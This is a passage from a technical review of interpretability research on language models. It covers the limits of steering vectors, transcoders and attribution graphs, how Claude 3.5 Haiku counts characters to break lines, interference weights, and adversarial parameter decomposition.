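*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that makes no assumption about the shape of the concept. During training, the later layers learn to handle the activations that normally reach them. A steering vector increases the tendency towards a concept, but it also moves the activation away from this usual region, and the further it moves, the less reliably the later layers process it.

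To separate the two effects, the researchers compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. With P₊ and P₋ as their probabilities, they defined

preference = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose each review starts with a probability of 30%, and steering lowers the favourable one to 8% and the other to 1%. The favourable review is now eight times as likely as the other, but the chance of getting either sensible review has fallen from 60% to 9%.

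In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. LoRA and direct weight changes gave similar curves without adding the same vector to every activation, so the loss of utility is not unique to steering vectors. Wu and colleagues likewise found that, with every steering method, models followed instructions less well as the strength increased.

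This account explains the damage from strong steering better than curvature does, since it also applies to concepts with straight representations. But Xu and colleagues fitted their curves to steering strength and did not measure how far each activation was from the usual region, so the good fit is stronger evidence for the pattern of decline than for the proposed cause. The account also does not obviously explain why moderate steering consistently reverses the behaviour on some inputs.

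The two explanations, curvature and excessive strength, partly overlap for a circle or a belief curve, because a straight line leaves the usual region where that region bends. They are easiest to tell apart on the path between two natural activations. If a concept varies along a straight line, the halfway point should be as ordinary as the ends. Wurgaft and colleagues moved only between two averages of natural activations and still got unnatural output in the middle, so excessive strength cannot be the reason. No equally clear test exists for behaviours such as power-seeking. The gains in *Curveball Steering* could come from following a curved concept or from staying closer to activations that the model can handle.

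### When the vector is not to blame

A vector can also fail because it is added in the wrong place. If a model has already copied the starting day to the last token and a researcher steers the original token in a later layer, the answer will still depend on the copy, however good the vector is. A second copy of the day within the same activation can have a similar effect.

Replacing the whole activation with one from a suitable example helps separate these cases. If the behaviour still does not change, the intervention was probably in the wrong location or a backup pathway compensated for it, and the experiment gives little evidence about the shape of the concept. If replacement works, the next step is to train a single vector directly for the behaviour, as ReFT-r1 does, and to try it at several strengths. If that succeeds, it would show that a single direction can steer the behaviour and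 that the original vector was a poor choice.

If a well-trained vector also fails, the right change probably depends on the input. This could happen because the model represents the behaviour along a curve, or because the dataset combines several behaviours, each with its own direction. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher needs examples with intermediate values and some idea of their order. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of days and ages before they fitted their curves. They say researchers still need to test whether the model's behaviour reveals any such geometry for sycophancy or persuasion.

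## What circuit analysis explains

Circuit analysis tries to find which features cause which others, and through which weights. A steering experiment can show that a direction affects a model's output, but not what sets the value along that direction or which later features respond to it. A list of SAE latents doesn't show these either.

Early circuits for language models consisted of whole attention heads and neurons, which often do several unrelated jobs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) builds circuits from sparse, interpretable features instead. The paper also reports that a classifier generalised better after a person inspected the features behind its decisions and removed those irrelevant to the task.

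### Transcoders

SAE latents describe the activations at one place in the model. Between two such places lies a feed-forward layer, whose neurons respond to the sum of everything active, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on all the others. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the layer itself. It takes the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

output ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

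The strengths and vectors work as in an SAE, which rebuilds its own input instead.

The direct effect of one latent on another is now simple. Latent s adds f_s d_s to the residual stream, and a later latent t reads the stream with its encoder vector e_t, so s contributes

f_s × (d_s · e_t)

to the input of t. Researchers call the part in brackets a virtual weight. It is the same for every text. If it is 0.3 and latent s has strength 2, then s adds 0.6 to the input of t.

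*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

### From a prompt to a graph

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the result chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (They had left out the easiest prompts, where the model was at least 80% confident.) Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow. To explain a single prompt, they therefore build an attribution graph, which corrects the errors for that prompt:

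1. Run the original model and record its activations. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one, add the difference back as an error term, so that all values match exactly.
2. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each latent is then an exact sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error terms.
3. Draw an edge for each contribution. Some edges run through attention, which carries a latent's output from one token to another.
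4. Prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, scale the sizes of the edges entering each node so that they sum to one, multiply the edges along each path to the output, and add up the paths. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Change some latents in the original model, and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

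The model completes one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote the word's initial, and these activate latents for saying "DAG". The researchers grouped similar latents by hand and suppressed each group. Suppressing a word's latents weakened those for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the latents for an acronym that starts with "DA".

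Such tests can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same output. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route leads from "sport" to sports in general and another from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing either route greatly changed the answer but had much less effect on the other route, so the two run mostly in parallel. Steering with a vector from each route could show that both matter, but not how they are connected.

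The connections may also help explain why many SAE latents steer the model poorly. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

The most detailed case so far concerns line breaking. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To continue one correctly, a model has to predict a newline when the next word would not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

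In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, bringing the line to only 46. The model receives tokens with no information about their length, and the text doesn't state the line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract to find the remaining space, and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet written.

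The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked at the activations in early layers. A linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985. However, when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

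A dictionary of sparse latents represented the same curve in pieces. Ten latents each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges for larger counts. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated the position between them. Activations rebuilt from these ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's vector.

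As with the numbers in GPT-J, a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close to tell apart. Making the vectors for large counts extremely long would not help, because normalisation would squeeze them back together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but use 150 dimensions. A rippled curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only a few dimensions, though it also makes some distant counts falsely similar. A simulation confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into the same kind of ripples.

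The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the newline tokens. Certain attention heads compare this width with the current line's count. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's by another, and attends most where the dot product of the results is largest. Before these multiplications, the vector for a count and the vector for the same width have a cosine of only about 0.25. Afterward, the cosine between a count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

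A simplified version shows why a curve makes this easy. Place counts and widths on a circle with 200 characters to a full turn, and let the head rotate every count forward by five characters, or 9 degrees. The dot product between count c and width k is then

cos(1.8° × (k − c − 5))

which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. One fixed matrix is enough for all lines. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would be a multiple of c × k, which keeps growing and has no peak at the boundary.

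On this circle the peak is broad, since the dot product is still 0.95 when 15 characters remain. Adding faster ripples to the curve would make the comparison sharper. For example, the contribution of a component that repeats every 40 characters would fall from 1 to 0 over the same ten characters.

A single head's output is still ambiguous. One head that Gurnee and colleagues studied gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. After finding the first head, they correctly predicted that there must be others. The model uses several heads with different rotations, and their outputs add up to a new curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

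To decide whether to break the line, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Suppose each had a single axis. "Aluminum", with its space, would be at (8, 9), because 8 characters remain and it needs 9, while "tin" would be at (8, 4). A dot product with (−1, 1) gives 1 for "aluminum" and −4 for "tin", so the model can break the line whenever the result is above zero. On real text, a flat boundary that the researchers fitted to average activations predicted newlines with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model counts and compares using curved representations, but it arranges the results so that the last step is linear.

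The character count comes mostly from attention in the first two layers. Each of several heads in effect multiplies the number of tokens since the newline by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of a single first-layer head lies almost along a line, but the summed outputs of several heads form a curve.

### Testing the account

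When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline but barely changed elsewhere. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. The newline prediction changed to match the new count, even when they edited only the six dimensions. A similar edit worked for the number of characters remaining.

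A more unusual test changed the text instead of the activations. In records of code changes, the symbol "@@" can mark a point where the character count should restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion.

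They also tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly pieces of code, and strings that distracted the counting heads more tended to lower it more. This is good evidence for the role of these heads, because the test used ordinary text and could easily have failed. The account is still incomplete, because the researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles words of more than one token.

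### Latents, curves and steering vectors

Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress in understanding line breaking with only probes and patching. They did not know to separate the character count from the line width, did not expect the width to appear only at newline tokens, and trained one-dimensional probes. An attribution graph gave them the list of variables they needed. It contained latents for the width of the previous line, the position in the current line, an approaching boundary and a word that would not fit.

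The graph was hard to read, though. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only by plotting their activity against the character count. Once they had the curves, they could describe many separate effects between latents for counts and widths as a single rotation. They call the extra difficulty of describing these effects one by one a "complexity tax". They could draw the curves only because they knew which quantity to measure and how to order its values. For the parts of the task that involve word meaning, they relied entirely on latents.

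Steering could not have replaced either description. A researcher could try to make the model break lines by adding a vector equal to the average activation before newlines minus the average activation elsewhere. If the texts had many different widths, a count of 42 characters would come before a newline in some and mid-line in others, so the averaging would mostly remove the count and keep the decision to break the line. The vector might work well, but it would reveal nothing about counting. A vector for "ten more characters" would fail for the same reason as one for "three days later". Even a vector that changed the newline prediction could have acted on the count, the width, the characters remaining or the next word. To find out which, the researcher would have to measure what happens between the intervention and the prediction.

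### Counting in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether other models count in the same way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular open models. Researchers from five organisations have reported replicating and extending the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals.

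T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve of character counts in several families of open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted the newline. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from how much wrapped text each model was trained on. The table shows how well a linear probe predicted the character count at each model's best layer, and how much of the variation between counts lay in three dimensions.

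| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Share in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models where the probe worked well, the average activations formed a smooth curve in the right order. Published SAEs for Llama and Gemma-2 also contained latents that each respond to a range of counts, and their peaks covered almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these latents often didn't describe them as tracking position. Unlike in Claude, the probe never worked best in the first two layers, and the curves needed about three dimensions instead of six.

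The shape therefore seems to be common, but T-Tech did not test the mechanism. It made no interventions and did not look for heads that compare count with width. Because every document had the same width, the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count. Curves for the two would look the same, so these experiments can't show which one a model represents.

### What the graphs leave out

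The line-breaking study shows what the method can achieve on a task that a model does often and well, but results on other prompts are often much poorer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, applied attribution graphs to behaviours such as planning rhymes and refusing requests. The paper estimates that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

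Error terms are one reason circuit analysis explains only part of a model's computation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the one for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, latents and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest started in error terms. Error terms can account for much more on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not explain why the model refused.

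Freezing attention causes a different gap. Asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a latent that was active on option B, but does not explain why the model attended to that option instead of the others. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it leaves out the step that selects the correct answer.

An attention score can be split up too, because it is a dot product between two activations. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) adds these pairs to attribution graphs. In the line-breaking study, the leading pair for one head was a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. This pair led the researchers to the rotation.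 However, the number of possible pairs grows as the square of the number of latents.

The transcoder may also reach the right output in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing latents in the 18-layer model and comparing the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

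Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter but risk hiding steps in the model's computation. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does strengthen the signal step by step, the graph hides this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the problem comes from what the transcoders' training rewards.

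Like SAEs, transcoders assume that features are single directions, so they also break curved features into pieces and split simple concepts across several latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. An onion code, which stores several tokens along one direction at different magnitudes, would presumably be scattered across many latents or end up in the error terms.

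### False connections from superposition

An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt. Researchers would like to predict its behavior on untried prompts by reading the virtual weights directly, since these weights are the same for every input. Superposition makes this difficult. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the weights between them overlap too.

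In the pentagon of five features, the network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so the weights between different features should be 0. Instead, they equal the overlaps between the features' vectors, and someone reading them might conclude that feature 0 excites feature 1 and inhibits feature 2. These connections do not help with the task, and Olah and colleagues call them interference weights.

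*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from the last token, "IN", to the output increases the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

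They scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much worse the model's predictions would become without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the token's most effective weights. However, not all large weights are spurious. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured the tokens one would expect.

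The one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of these raised the loss by only 0.01, but left about 100 million. Nearly half of a random sample of all the virtual weights were helpful on average, so the remaining weights were not mostly noise. About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still several million. The researchers conclude that filtering alone won't produce a readable circuit and that they need a better set of units.

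Attribution graphs reduce the problem because they include only latents that are active on the same prompt. This is why Anthropic's researchers started using graphs for single prompts, though a graph's description of one prompt may not hold for others.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

One response is to replace transcoders with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also works with neurons as nodes, although neurons did worse than transcoder latents in their comparisons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits built from neurons can be sparse.

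A more radical alternative splits up the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object that a transcoder computes in a different way from the layer it replaces, so it is hard to relate its latents to the weights that do the work. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

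W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with one vector v and outputs a multiple of one vector u. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter on any input, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output. To enforce this, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. When they allowed more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders kept splitting their latents. The method also works on attention. One pair of pieces made the model attend to recent tokens through several heads at once, and analyzing single heads would not have revealed this.

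The adversary also mattered for circuits. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without the adversary, the researchers found a circuit of six pieces, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that the verb "lost" may be followed by a pronoun. Alone, these pieces raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the adversary could leave some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces promote "her" but do not suppress the paths that favour other words. A circuit that withstood the adversary better needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443.

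Any circuit that researchers find by switching everything else off can produce the right answer and still omit most of the computation. It is less clear how strict the test should be, because an adversary may find combinations that never occur in normal use, and Braun and colleagues themselves say that complete robustness would not be desirable.

The decomposition is also imperfect by their own test. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstands 20 steps of the adversary's search reasonably well but fails badly after 160. It lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. Turner and colleagues also expect interference to remain, with similar false connections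 appearing when one piece writes to the residual stream and another reads from it.

The pieces do allow a more selective change than a steering vector. Braun and colleagues took one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. A steering vector that favours the letter "o" would push towards it at every token, whereas the edited piece writes strongly only where it detects the start of an emoticon.
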